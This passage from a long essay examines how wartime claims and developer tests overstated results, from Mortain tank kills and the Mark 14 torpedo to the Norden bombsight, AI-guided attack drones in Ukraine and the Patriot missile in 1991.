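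The Germans withdrew on 11 August, and the next day British researchers began searching the battlefield. One team belonged to the army and another to the RAF's own Second Tactical Air Force. They found 78 armoured vehicles. Aircraft had destroyed 21 of them and American ground troops 29. The Germans had abandoned nine intact and wrecked four themselves, and the researchers could not tell what had happened to the other 15.

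The overclaim ratio is therefore 7.3 if aircraft are credited only with the 21, and 4.3 if they are also credited with all the unexplained wrecks. The army researchers used the second figure to conclude, in Operational Research Group's *Operational Research in Northwest Europe* (1946), that pilots claimed about four times as many vehicles as they had destroyed. The researchers thought it very unlikely that aircraft had caused all the unexplained wrecks, because some lay well away from the main air attacks and there had been heavy ground fighting.

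The researchers rejected the explanation that the Germans had towed their wrecks away, since German repair units were already leaving Normandy. Those units would also have had better candidates for repair than destroyed tanks, because the pilots had called another 43 tanks probably destroyed and 56 damaged. The teams could have missed some wrecks. They searched widely, but by their own account their search from a light aircraft did not work very well. Even so, they would have had to miss a great many wrecks to close a gap of more than 100 tanks.

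The claims were also implausible given what the RAF knew about its rockets. An analysis of combat results from April and May 1944 put the chance of hitting a tank with a salvo of eight rockets at about 0.7 percent. At that rate, 84 hits would take 12,000 salvos. Pilots at Mortain probably did better, because the tanks were crowded into narrow lanes, but not enough to justify the claims. A rocket threw up smoke and earth whether or not it hit a tank, and a pilot diving through anti-aircraft fire had little time to see which had happened.

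The RAF disputed the Mortain report, and the argument went on long after the battle. It had a reasonable case that wrecks were the wrong thing to count. Its own narrative of the campaign, *Liberation of North West Europe*, argues that the best evidence for the effect of its aircraft comes from the Germans, and draws heavily on the war diary of their Seventh Army. The army researchers agreed that the air attacks had caused great confusion and helped defeat the offensive. After an earlier attack, on a column near the village of La Baleine, they had found a Panther tank standing on the road in perfect condition, with all its fuel and ammunition. A pilot who frightens a crew into abandoning a tank has put it out of action, but a search for rocket damage would miss it. Although the pilots were badly wrong about how many tanks they had destroyed, they were probably right that they had helped stop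 the German offensive at Mortain.

Much larger claims followed later in August, when the Germans retreated through a narrowing gap near Falaise. *Disaster from the Air*, a newspaper report of 21 August, credited Allied aircraft with completely destroying more than 1,250 vehicles and 99 tanks by midnight on a single day. Some totals did not separate destroyed vehicles from damaged ones. A Canadian wing's record score of 211 vehicles on 14 August counted those its pilots had reported as "destroyed, smoking, or damaged", according to the Government of Canada's official history.

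The army's researchers spent weeks on the line of retreat. In the worst stretch, which they named the Shambles, they counted about 3,000 vehicles, tanks and guns. Aircraft had done much more damage to lorries than to tanks. In a sample of 153 lorries and cars nearby, 84 had bullet or cannon holes from air attack, and 77 of those had burned. Further on, towards the Seine, the researchers closely examined about two-thirds of the 150 tanks and self-propelled guns they found, and could not attribute any of the losses to rockets. Germans short of fuel and stuck in traffic had abandoned or burned many of them. A pilot's report of a destroyed lorry was therefore much more likely to be true than a report of a destroyed tank.

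The survey also found a likely source of double counting. Local people told the researchers that aircraft had machine-gunned one armoured troop carrier twelve times after its crew had left it by the road, out of petrol. Marks on the road and nearby buildings supported the story. Unless a vehicle had burned, pilots could not tell that it was already out of action, so each attack could have added another claim.

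### German and Japanese losses on paper

The RAF fought the Battle of Britain largely over its own country, where it could examine wrecks, but many German aircraft fell into the sea, and others made it home after a British pilot had counted them as destroyed. Between 10 July and 31 October 1940 the RAF claimed to have destroyed 2,698 German aircraft. German loss returns, which the British obtained after the war, recorded 1,733 losses, an overclaim ratio of 1.6.

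The ratio was about twice as high on 15 September, which Britain commemorates as the turning point. The RAF claimed 185 aircraft, and German records show about 60 losses. The fighting that day was also unusually crowded. In one action, according to RAF Museum figures, Fighter Command sent up 254 Spitfires and Hurricanes against a raid of 25 Dornier bombers, with more than 100 German fighters also in the air. Double counting should inflate claims most in a battle like this.

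German claims were even less accurate. The Germans claimed to have destroyed about 3,050 British aircraft over the whole battle, when the RAF lost 915 fighters. They could not inspect wrecks in Kent, and they used their pilots' totals to estimate what the RAF had left. In mid-August German intelligence estimated that the British had about 300 serviceable fighters, when Fighter Command had at least twice as many. German commanders therefore kept expecting the RAF to collapse, though it was not close to doing so.

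Gunners in American heavy bombers had the least chance of counting correctly. They flew in tight formations so that many guns could fire at one attacker, and a German fighter that rolled over and dived away after its attack could look as if it were going down. The US Eighth Air Force knew of the problem and tightened its rules early in 1943. A gunner could claim a fighter as destroyed only if he saw it break up, fall completely in flames or lose its pilot by parachute. The rules reduced wishful thinking, but several gunners could still see the same fighter destroyed and each claim it.

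On 17 August 1943, when the Americans bombed factories at Schweinfurt and Regensburg, their gunners claimed to have shot down 288 German fighters. German records show about 27 lost, some of them to Allied escort fighters, so the gunners overclaimed by a factor of at least 10. The Americans lost 60 bombers that day, each with a crew of about ten. If the gunners had destroyed 288 fighters, commanders could have regarded the battle as a success despite these losses, but on the German figures it was a severe defeat. The Eighth Air Force returned to Schweinfurt on 14 October, again with escorts for only part of the journey, and lost another 60 bombers.

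American submarine captains claimed to have sunk about 4,000 Japanese ships, totalling 10 million tons. The Joint Army-Navy Assessment Committee compared the claims with Japanese records and published its results in 1947, crediting submarines with 1,314 ships and 5.3 million tons. Some of the excess came from explosions that captains heard but did not see. Captains also tended to overestimate the size of ships they saw briefly through a periscope.

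The overclaim ratio is 3.0 by number of ships and 1.9 by tonnage. The tonnage ratio is fairer because the committee left out merchant ships of less than 500 tons. A captain's true claim to have sunk a small coastal vessel could not appear in the official total. Small vessels add little tonnage, so leaving them out hardly affects the tonnage ratio.

The committee's list also had errors. Japanese records were incomplete, and it was often unclear whether a submarine, an aircraft or a mine had sunk a ship. The committee credited USS Tang with 24 sinkings, and a later review of Japanese sources raised the number to 33. A strict reviewer with poor records will reject some true claims, so former captains had good reason to complain. But such corrections restore only a small part of the 4.7 million tons that the committee removed.

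### The victory off Formosa that never happened

In October 1944 American aircraft carriers attacked airfields on Formosa, now Taiwan, to prepare for the invasion of the Philippines. Japan sent hundreds of aircraft against them over several days. Many had barely trained crews, and many attacked at dusk or after dark. The survivors reported great fires on the water, some of which were probably burning Japanese aircraft. Headquarters officers added up the reports with little attempt to remove duplicates, and on 19 October the Japanese high command announced that its airmen had sunk 11 aircraft carriers, two battleships and several smaller warships.

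The Japanese airmen had crippled two American cruisers and slightly damaged a few other vessels, but they had sunk no ships and had lost several hundred aircraft. Emperor Hirohito issued a message of congratulation, and crowds celebrated in Japanese cities. The navy sent cruisers and destroyers to finish off the remains of the American fleet, but they turned back when it became clear how much of that fleet was still afloat.

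The consequences for the Japanese army were much worse. It had planned to fight its main battle for the Philippines on Luzon, the largest island, and to defend the other islands with the troops already there. When the Americans landed on Leyte on 20 October, the high command believed the American fleet had lost most of its carriers, and decided to fight the decisive battle there instead. General Yamashita, who commanded in the Philippines, objected but had to obey. The army shipped about 45,000 more men to Leyte, but the American fleet was still afloat. American aircraft sank many of the transports, often with the troops' weapons and supplies, and most of the men who got ashore died on the island.

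The navy could have prevented this. Its reconnaissance aircraft had sighted intact American carriers by 16 October, and its staff officers had begun to see that the claims were wrong, but they did not tell the army. Correcting the figures would have meant admitting to a rival service, and to the emperor, that the navy's greatest victory in two years had not happened.

### Strict grading of U-boat kills

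Some wartime assessments were close to the truth. A committee at the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, graded every reported attack on a German submarine, from "known sunk" down to no damage. For the highest grade it generally wanted prisoners, bodies or unmistakable wreckage. A patch of oil was not enough, because a damaged submarine could leak oil and escape.

The Admiralty had a practical reason to be strict, because it used the number of surviving U-boats to decide how many escorts it needed. An inflated count of sinkings would have left convoys with too little protection. Crews did not decide the grades, and might resent a "probably damaged" after hunting a submarine for a whole day.

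Politicians found the strict assessments inconvenient. In January 1940 Churchill, the minister in charge of the Admiralty, said in a broadcast that Germany had almost certainly lost half the U-boats with which it began the war. It had begun with 57 and had lost nine. In April Captain Arthur Talbot, the director of anti-submarine warfare, put the number lost at 19. Churchill thought this far too low, and Talbot soon went back to sea. German records show about 23 losses by then, including accidents, so Talbot's figure was slightly low.

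A rule that requires wreckage will tend to undercount sinkings, because some submarines sink without leaving any. Later in the war, prisoners and decoded German signals helped the assessors find out about such losses. Postwar research has changed the credit for many individual sinkings but has changed the totals much less. For example, a boat thought to have been sunk by one ship's depth charges sometimes turned out to have hit a mine weeks later.

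### When the corrections arrived

| Claim | Claimed | Confirmed | Overclaim ratio | When the correction came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night bombers within five miles, 1941 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Within four weeks |
| Tanks destroyed from the air at Mortain | 153 | 21 to 36 | 4.3 to 7.3 | Within weeks, after the battle |
| German aircraft, Battle of Britain | 2,698 | 1,733 | 1.6 | After the war |
| German fighters, bomber gunners, 17 August 1943 | 288 | At most 27 | At least 10 | After the war |
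| Japanese tonnage sunk by US submarines | 10 million | 5.3 million | 1.9 | 1947 |
| US carriers sunk off Formosa | 11 | 0 | No finite ratio | Within days, but only inside the navy |
| U-boats sunk by April 1940 (Talbot) | 19 | About 23 | 0.8 | Strict from the start |

The figures in the table can't be used to rank honesty, because they rest on different standards and periods. Butt's ratio of 3 to 1 compares crews' reports with a very loose standard of success, and it would be much higher if he had required hits on the target. The Formosa and gunners' figures come from exceptional days. The submarine total covers almost four years, long enough for good and bad reports to average out.

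False claims did most harm when commanders used them to estimate the enemy's remaining strength, as the Germans did in 1940 and the Japanese in 1944. The RAF was able to win the Battle of Britain despite its inflated figures because it planned its defence around its own losses and reserves, which it could count. American submarines destroyed most of Japan's merchant fleet even though their captains claimed nearly twice the true tonnage. Correcting a claim early therefore did not always matter more than correcting it late.

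Bomber Command and the Japanese navy each had evidence contradicting their crews' reports before anyone outside the service did. In Britain, Cherwell could demand the photographs and take the results straight to Churchill. Nobody in Tokyo with similar access was checking the navy's claims, and the army committed its troops to Leyte several days after naval officers learned that the American carriers were still afloat.

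## Developers' tests repeated by users: torpedoes, bombsights and AI-guided drones

A maker's claim about how a weapon works is easier to check than a claim about how many aircraft were shot down in the Battle of Britain, because the weapon's users can repeat the maker's test. American submariners did this with the Mark 14 torpedo in 1942 and 1943. They showed that it ran too deep and often failed to explode when it hit a ship, although the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance had tested it extensively and believed it was ready for war.

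### A depth recorder with the torpedo's own error

The Mark 14 was 21 feet long and could travel 4,500 yards at 46 knots. A device near its tail sensed the water pressure and moved the rudders to hold it at the depth the crew had set. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, so staff at the Bureau's torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island, wanted to recover the ones they tested. They replaced the warhead with an exercise head full of liquid, which emptied at the end of the run and let the torpedo float.

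According to the chapter *Torpedoes* in the Bureau's official history, these tests became unrealistic when the Bureau increased the warhead's explosive charge from 507 to 668 pounds. Until then, exercise heads had closely matched the warheads. Torpedoes fired in war were therefore heavier at the front than those Newport had tested, and tended to run deeper. Exercises at sea did not reveal the problem because crews set torpedoes to pass under the target ship, to avoid damaging the ship or the torpedo, and nobody measured how far below the ship they passed.

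Newport measured depth with a recorder in the exercise head, and the recorder had the same error as the torpedo. Both worked out depth from water pressure. That is reliable for an object at rest, but water flowing past a moving torpedo presses harder on some parts than on others. According to a technical history from the Naval Submarine League, the extra pressure on the nose at 45 knots was equivalent to 88 feet of depth. Near the tail, the pressure was lower than in still water, so the depth device there read too shallow, and the torpedo dived until the reading matched the setting. The recorder sat at a point where the pressure was too low by almost the same amount. If both instruments read 10 feet too shallow, a torpedo set for 10 feet would run at 20, and the recorder would show 10.

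Tests of the recorder in a tank of still water showed no error, because no flow disturbed the pressure. The error also grew with the square of the speed, so it was nearly twice as large at 46 knots as at 33. Newport sometimes fired torpedoes through nets to see where the holes were, which could have exposed the fault. But the nets drifted in the current and were hard to measure, so when a net and the recorder disagreed, the staff believed the recorder.

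The Bureau had a warning in 1938, when half the torpedoes in a destroyer exercise off California failed. Many came up from 90 feet of water with mud on their heads, but the officer the Bureau sent to investigate gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance or rough handling. In October 1941 Newport's own tests suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but the Bureau did not tell the submarine commands until the following spring. The Bureau blamed the light exercise heads, which caused only part of the error.

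### Lockwood's nets

On 24 December 1941, USS Sargo fired 12 torpedoes at four targets and hit nothing. In *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (2017), Cox, the director of the Navy's own history office, writes that the Bureau first responded to such reports by blaming the submarine captains. Several captains lost their commands, and Cox thinks only some of them deserved to.

In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had just taken command of the submarines in the Southwest Pacific, ordered a test in Australia. From a distance of 850 yards, USS Skipjack fired a torpedo through a net. The crew had set the torpedo to run 10 feet deep, but the hole it left was 25 feet down. More shots gave similar results, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, an essay by a former commander of the American submarine force.

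The Bureau rejected the test because of the torpedoes' trim, or balance in the water. The objection was reasonable. The Bureau knew from its own exercise heads that trim affects depth, and an error of 15 feet was larger than the 10 or 11 feet that later measurements supported. When Lockwood's staff altered the exercise heads to meet the objection and fired again, the torpedoes still ran deep.

Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, then told the Bureau to correct the fault. It investigated again, and on 1 August 1942 it informed the fleet that the Mark 14 ran 10 feet too deep. Submarines in the Pacific had fired more than 800 torpedoes by the time of Lockwood's tests. Crews could allow for the error at once by setting the torpedoes to run shallower. The permanent repair moved the pressure sensor inside the torpedo, where the flow of water did not affect it.

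### Two faulty exploders

Once torpedoes ran at the right depth, other failures became more common. The Mark 14's exploder, the Mark 6, could set off the warhead in two ways. A magnetic sensor was supposed to detect a ship's effect on the earth's magnetic field and explode the torpedo beneath the hull, where the ship had no armour. If the torpedo struck the ship instead, the impact released a firing pin.

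The Bureau carried out only one destructive test of the magnetic exploder before the war, on 8 May 1926, when a torpedo sank an old submarine with the first shot. Most later tests took place at the same magnetic latitude, that of Newport, where the earth's magnetic field slopes at about 60 degrees to the horizontal. Near the magnetic equator the field is almost level, and a sensor of this type works much less well. Submariners could not discover this themselves, because the Bureau kept the exploder secret and supplied a dummy version until the summer of 1941.

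When torpedoes ran too deep, many passed too far below the ship for the magnetic sensor to detect it. The Bureau had made this worse early in 1942 by suggesting a setting 10 feet below the enemy's keel, which in practice sent torpedoes 20 feet below it. When crews chose shallower settings, torpedoes entered the ship's magnetic field sooner, and some exploded about 50 feet short, which looked like a perfect hit through a periscope.

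The Bureau estimated from combat reports that no more than 2 percent of torpedoes exploded early, while submariners thought the figure was about 10 percent. Both estimates depended on what captains could see, and better evidence came from the enemy, as it did for many combat claims that investigators corrected after the war. The Americans decoded Japanese radio messages describing early explosions, and Lockwood, by then commander of the Pacific Fleet's submarines, used them to persuade Admiral Chester Nimitz to order the magnetic sensors turned off. Cox and the Naval Submarine League date the order to 24 June 1943, while the official history dates it to 24 July.

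The firing pin now had to set off every warhead. On 24 July USS Tinosa fired 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese tanker. The crew claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvoes produced explosions. The captain took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where staff inspected it and found it in good condition. Lockwood then ordered his men to fire two torpedoes at the underwater cliffs of Kahoolawe, a Hawaiian island. One failed to explode. Technicians took it apart and found that the pin had moved but had not struck the explosive cap hard enough.

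The pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path, along two guides. In a square hit at full speed, the shock pressed the pin against the guides or bent the guides. The same mechanism had worked well in a 33.5-knot torpedo, but the forces at 46 knots were nearly twice as great. A glancing hit produced less force, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to fail.

The staff at Pearl Harbor ran a cheaper test by filling warheads with concrete and dropping them on a steel plate. Seven of the first ten exploders failed. The Council of American Ambassadors gives the height of the drop as 90 feet, and the official history as 900. An object that falls 90 feet lands at about 45 knots, close to the speed of the torpedo, so the smaller figure must be right. When the staff tilted the plate to produce a glancing blow, the exploders worked. A lighter pin fixed the fault, and USS Barb sailed with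 20 corrected torpedoes on 30 September 1943, nearly 22 months after the United States entered the war.

The faults were hard to separate because a crew usually saw only whether the target sank. Suppose that half of all well-aimed torpedoes run too deep and that 70 percent of the others fail to explode. Only 15 in 100 will work. Fixing the depth error would raise that to 30, but a captain who still saw 70 failures in 100 might reasonably doubt that anything had been fixed. Sometimes the faults cancelled out. A torpedo that should have hit the side of a ship could pass underneath and still damage it, because the magnetic sensor set it off below the hull.

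### The Bureau's defence

According to the official history, the Bureau was short of money and torpedoes. The whole Navy had less than $350 million a year from 1923 to 1934, and a torpedo cost about as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine. In 1937 Newport was making two and a half torpedoes per working day. By January 1938 the Bureau expected to be 2,425 torpedoes short by mid-1942, even without a war. Every torpedo it destroyed in a test would have added to the shortage.

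The Bureau could also point to the fleet's own figures. In mid-1943 the Pacific submarine command reported more than 600 hits from more than 1,800 torpedoes fired, and only nine failures of the contact exploder. The official history says the report was wrong, but it came from submariners. Some captains reported hits with more than 60 percent of their torpedoes, while others with the same equipment reported less than 10 percent. An engineer in Washington had some reason to conclude that the less successful captains were missing their targets.

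But lack of money does not explain the depth error. Lockwood's net tests used exercise heads and did not have to destroy any torpedoes. Budget cuts affected the magnetic exploder less than other projects, yet the Bureau sank only one ship with it. Rear Admiral William Blandy, the head of the Bureau, wrote to Newport in 1943 that much of the work "could and should have been accomplished years ago", even with peacetime funds. He ordered that every new torpedo device be tested in conditions as close as possible to battle before the Navy adopted it.

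Germany's torpedoes had almost the same three faults as the American ones, so the problem was not limited to one American office. But the Japanese had fired live torpedoes at target ships before the war, and their torpedoes were reliable.

The submariners' accounts also favoured their own side. One later wrote that they had solved all three problems without help from Newport or Washington. The Naval Submarine League calls this an overstatement. The Bureau found the firing-pin fault in its own tests by shooting at armour plate in Chesapeake Bay, and the final repair combined the submariners' lighter pin with the Bureau's stronger spring.

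### The Norden bombsight on the range and in battle

The Norden bombsight fell short of its maker's claim even in practice bombing. A bombardier entered the aircraft's speed and height and kept the target in the sight, which calculated when to release the bombs. In 1940 Theodore Barth, president of the company that made it, said that a 15-foot square was not "a very difficult target to hit from an altitude of 30,000 feet". *Daylight Precision Bombing* (Correll, 2008) records that in everyday practice that year, Army bombardiers missed by an average of 400 feet from half that height.

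The Army's planners did not believe the company. In their training records, a heavy bomber at 20,000 feet had a 1.2 percent chance of hitting a square 100 feet across, which would make its chance of hitting Barth's 15-foot square about 1 in 3,700. The 1942 air war plan, in *AWPD 42 Tab C*, assumed even lower accuracy, with an average error of 1,000 feet from 20,000 feet, which would put about half the bombs within that distance of the aiming point.

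Even this was too optimistic. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1987), a reprint of official reports from 1945 and 1946, found that only about 20 percent of the bombs aimed at precision targets in Europe fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point.

| Bombing | Height in feet | Share within 1,000 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Practice, 1940 | 15,000 | About 99 percent (calculated) |
| Assumption in the 1942 plan | 20,000 | About 50 percent (calculated) |
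| Eighth Air Force, 1943 | Varied | 16 percent |
| Europe, whole war | Varied | About 20 percent |
| Europe, February 1945 | Varied | 70 percent |

The calculated figures assume that bombs fall in a normal distribution around the aiming point. Correll gives a higher wartime average of about 31 percent for each of the three main American bomber forces he covers. The totals probably include different missions.

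Height explains only a little of the gap between practice and battle. If errors grow in proportion to height, an average miss of 400 feet from 15,000 feet becomes 560 feet from 21,000 feet, the Eighth Air Force's average bombing height. At that accuracy, more than 90 percent of bombs would still fall within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. The Survey blames cloud, industrial haze, smoke screens, anti-aircraft fire and hurried training. German fighters also forced the bombers to fly in close formation. In many raids only the best bombardier used his bombsight and the other crews dropped their bombs when he did, so the bombs fell in a pattern wider than many of the targets.

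The sight itself also had limits. For a bomber at 23,000 feet, errors of two miles an hour in speed and 25 feet in height shifted the point of impact by 115 feet. That is enough to miss a 15-foot square, but it is small compared with most misses over Germany. Over Japan, winds of up to 250 miles an hour could push a bomber across the target faster than the sight could compensate for. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey reported that, before 9 March 1945, less than 10 percent of the bombs American aircraft dropped on Japan from about 30,000 feet hit their target areas.

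The improvement late in the war is good evidence that battle conditions reduced accuracy more than the bombsight's own limits did. By early 1945 the Germans had few fighters left, the Eighth Air Force was bombing from much lower altitudes, and accuracy had risen several times over with bombsights of the same basic design. Better crews and tactics also helped, so the exact share of each cause is unknown. But no improvement in conditions brought accuracy close to what Barth had claimed. At Hiroshima, a specially chosen crew used a Norden sight from 30,700 feet, and the bomb exploded 800 feet to one side of the aiming point.

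### AI-guided drones in trials and in Ukraine

Several firms now sell attack drones that use AI to recognise a target and fly themselves into it, usually after a person has approved the attack. There is little public evidence about them, and most of it comes from leaked documents and press reports of short trials.

Stark, a Berlin company founded in 2024, took four of its Virtus drones to a British Army exercise in Kenya in 2025. It launched two, and both missed by a wide margin, according to Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*. Two more attempts in front of German forces also missed. Jalopnik's *Peter Thiel-Funded War Drone Demonstration Goes Up In Flames (Literally)* reports that Helsing, a rival German company, scored five hits at the British exercise and 17 at the German trial. Stark replied that it had crashed "a hundred times" because that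 was how it tested.

The company had a point, because four shots with an early version reveal little about a later one. By December 2025 Germany's most senior general was citing hit probabilities above 90 percent in army tests, according to DroneXL (2026). Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) reports that Virtus passed trials with live warheads in August 2026 and Helsing's HX-2 passed in November. Germany's parliament will not let the army buy either drone in quantity until that drone has passed all its qualification tests.

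The HX-2 offers the clearest comparison between trials and combat. Helsing (2026) stated in January that the drone had hit rates "very close to or of 100%" in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. Politico's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026), which cites internal German defence ministry information, reports that the drone reached its target in 5 of 14 combat missions, or 36 percent. Most of the failures came from technical problems such as unstable video, not Russian countermeasures.

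Helsing replied that the sample was too small to support a conclusion. Fourteen missions are too few for a precise estimate, and the true success rate could plausibly be between 13 and 65 percent. But they are enough to show that the trial results did not hold on those missions. If every mission had a 90 percent chance of success, the chance of five or fewer successes in 14 would be about 1 in 800,000. It is unclear from the documents whether Germany is buying the same version of the drone.

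Another leaked ministry presentation, reported by Kyiv Post, gave a different rate, with only 25 percent of the drones taking off in frontline tests by one Ukrainian regiment. A ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's leadership had not reviewed or approved the document, and Helsing said that more than six Ukrainian units had asked for the drone. A reporter for DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) watched one crew near Pokrovsk struggle to start the motor, launch on the second attempt and give up when clouds came in. On its next mission, in better weather, the crew hit a truck. The soldiers praised the drone's speed, and their sergeant said Helsing had improved an earlier model after complaints. Rozouvan's *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (October 2026) reported rising demand from frontline units.

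The German army has apparently allowed for the difference between trials and combat. It expects at least 25 percent of its attack drones to hit their targets in battle, according to hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026).

Claims by the American company Anduril are harder to assess. The Defense Post reports its founder's statement that the company's Altius drones destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars" of Russian equipment. In November 2025 two Altius drones crashed in US Air Force tests in Florida, one after a dive of 8,000 feet, according to the test summary quoted in OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Anduril told Reuters that such failures were "isolated examples" in hundreds of tests. Britain's defence ministry says the Ukrainian Navy is satisfied with the drones, according to DroneXL (2025). None of these statements includes the count of launches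 and hits needed to calculate a success rate.

### What the user can find out

A developer can test only for conditions it has thought of and can reproduce. The engineers at Newport tried to imitate service conditions for the magnetic exploder, but they could not reproduce the Pacific's magnetic field in Rhode Island. Users test a weapon as they receive it, where they will use it and with ordinary crews, so they can find faults no one suspected, including those that appear only when several parts work together.

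Users can also bring their own measuring equipment. Lockwood's nets were crude, but their errors were unrelated to the torpedo's. If he had borrowed a recorder from Newport, he would have got the same result as Newport. Similarly, an outside laboratory that re-runs a flawed AI test will get the developer's score.

Using a weapon in combat is not the same as testing it, as the report of nine failures in 1,800 torpedoes shows. The submariners learned much more when they fired at a net or a cliff, because they knew what the torpedo should do and could examine the result. But the nets showed only that the Mark 14 ran deep. Finding out why took someone who understood how water flows around a torpedo. The developer is usually better placed to find the cause, once it accepts that the fault is real.

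## The Patriot missile's success rate in the 1991 Gulf War

Lockwood could check the Bureau's figures by firing more torpedoes at a net, but nobody could repeat the Patriot's battles of January and February 1991. Every estimate of the missile's success rate has therefore relied on whatever evidence survived the war. That evidence was poor, and the official rate fell from 100 percent to 59 percent in a little over a year.

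The Patriot began as an anti-aircraft missile, and the US Army later adapted it to stop short-range ballistic missiles. The PAC-2, the version the Army used in the Gulf, explodes near its target and sprays metal pellets, which are likely to destroy a warhead only within 5 to 10 metres. Its targets were Soviet-designed Scud missiles that Iraq had lengthened to fly further. They came down faster than the missiles the Army had prepared for, and most of them broke up as they fell, so a Patriot crew had to find one warhead among falling debris.

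### From 100 percent to 59 percent

Iraq fired about 80 Scuds at Israel, Saudi Arabia and their neighbours, and American officers announced the Patriot's results at daily briefings. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), a report for Congress, collected their statements. On 26 January a briefer said that Patriots had intercepted all nine Scuds fired the night before. He added that one warhead had fallen on Riyadh and exploded, killing one person and injuring about 23. An "interception" therefore meant a Patriot had hit some part of the missile. By the briefer's count, 16 of the 18 interceptions over Saudi Arabia so far had destroyed the Scud completely.

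Four days later General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, told reporters that Patriots had engaged 33 Scuds and destroyed them all. On 15 February President George Bush told workers at Raytheon's Patriot factory that the missiles had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds, though he said that not every interception meant total destruction. Lieutenant General Thomas Kelly, who briefed reporters at the Pentagon, warned on 25 January that it was very hard to tell what had happened in an attack even hours later, but within a week he too was reporting 33 hits out of 33.

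In March 1991 the Army told Congress that Patriots had intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds they had fired at, or 96 percent. That count left out the worst failure of the war, on 25 February, when a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), explained that the battery there did not fire because a software error made it look for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky. The error grew the longer the system ran, and the battery had been running for more than 100 hours. The Army later counted Dhahran as a failure.

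After March the Army gave separate success rates for Saudi Arabia and Israel. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, combined them using the best public estimates of the number of engagements, about 28 over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel. An engagement covers all the Patriots fired at one Scud. In May 1991 the Army claimed 80 percent in Saudi Arabia and 50 percent in Israel, which makes about 30 successes in 44 engagements, or 69 percent. In April 1992 it lowered the rates to 70 and 40 percent, which makes about 26 successes, or 59 percent. The exact number of engagements was secret, so the total of 44 could be off by about two.

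The 26 successes included about 22 warheads that the Army believed Patriots had destroyed or disabled. In the other four, it believed a Patriot had pushed the warhead off course or weakened its explosion. Sullivan and colleagues, a panel of physicists, doubted that Patriots had pushed warheads off course, because a few 50-gram pellets could not push a warhead far unless they damaged it in a way that changed how it flew.

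The Army had high confidence in only about 11 of the warhead kills, or 25 percent of engagements. The deputy project manager told the GAO that "high confidence" meant the scorers were surer of these cases than of the others, not that they were certain. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reviewed the 11 and found strong evidence for about four, or 9 percent of engagements. Such evidence included a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or holes in it, or radar data showing a Scud slowing down sharply with debris around it. For the other seven, the Army had computer data suggesting an interception and no report of damage on the ground.

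| Date | Figure | Count | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 1991 | 100 percent | 33 of 33 | Scuds "destroyed" |
| 15 February 1991 | 98 percent | 41 of 42 | Scuds intercepted |
| March 1991 | 96 percent | 45 of 47 | Scuds intercepted, out of those fired at |
| May 1991 | 69 percent | About 30 of 44 | Warheads destroyed, disabled or diverted |
| April 1992 | 59 percent | About 26 of 44 | The same, after a second Army study |
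| April 1992 | 25 percent | About 11 of 44 | Warhead kills in which the Army had high confidence |
| September 1992 | 9 percent | About 4 of 44 | Warhead kills with strong evidence, according to the GAO |

### How a miss could count as a kill

Many of the first reports of success came from the Patriot's own equipment. A radar fuse in the missile sets off its warhead when it senses a target, and a missile that finds no target destroys itself. If a Patriot exploded at about the time and place the computer had predicted, the operator's console showed a probable kill. But the Patriot office's chief engineer told the GAO that the fuse could go off at up to six times the required distance, when there was little or no chance of destroying the incoming warhead, and the system would still record a kill. The Patriot's pellets spread out as they travel, so the chance of a hit falls with the square of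 the distance and is about 36 times lower at six times the distance.

The console also could not show whether the Patriot had exploded beside a warhead or a piece of fuel tank. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992), at least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots fired in the war went after debris or false targets. On their first day of operations in Israel, Patriot batteries reported hitting missiles that went on to explode on the ground.

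Evidence from the ground could have corrected errors in the console data, but the Army counted a lack of evidence as success. Whenever it claimed a warhead kill, it cited the absence of ground damage. Its main source for Saudi Arabia was a draft report by the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, which assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless someone found damage. In *Operation Desert Storm*, testimony for the GAO, Davis (1992) pointed out that some units had never looked for damage. The draft covered only about a third of the Saudi engagements. One engineer had done the fieldwork in 24 days, reaching each site days or weeks after the impact, when people had often filled in the crater and removed the debris. One of the photographs supposedly showed a warhead that a Patriot had disabled, but the object was a fuel tank.

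Many Scuds came down in the desert or the sea, where a warhead could explode without anyone reporting damage. Hildreth estimated that this could apply to about a fifth of the Army's claimed warhead kills. Other warheads failed on their own. One dud landed in Israel before the first Patriots arrived, and a witness told Hildreth that some warheads contained only concrete. In a crowded city, a lack of damage is reasonable evidence that a warhead did not explode. The Army claimed a much lower success rate in Israel, where most targets were urban and investigators went quickly to each site, than in Saudi Arabia, where the searches were patchy. Different crews and tactics may explain some of the gap, but more thorough searching would also lower the claimed rate in Israel.

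Good recordings would have made much of this guesswork unnecessary. Many air-defence radars record their data automatically, but Patriot units did not routinely run recorders, apparently because the Army feared they would make the system malfunction. Crew members could press a button to print the tracking data for that moment, but few thought to do so during a missile attack. Hildreth found printouts for only about a fifth of the claimed warhead kills. The Israelis attached recorders to a few units late in the war but collected very little data.

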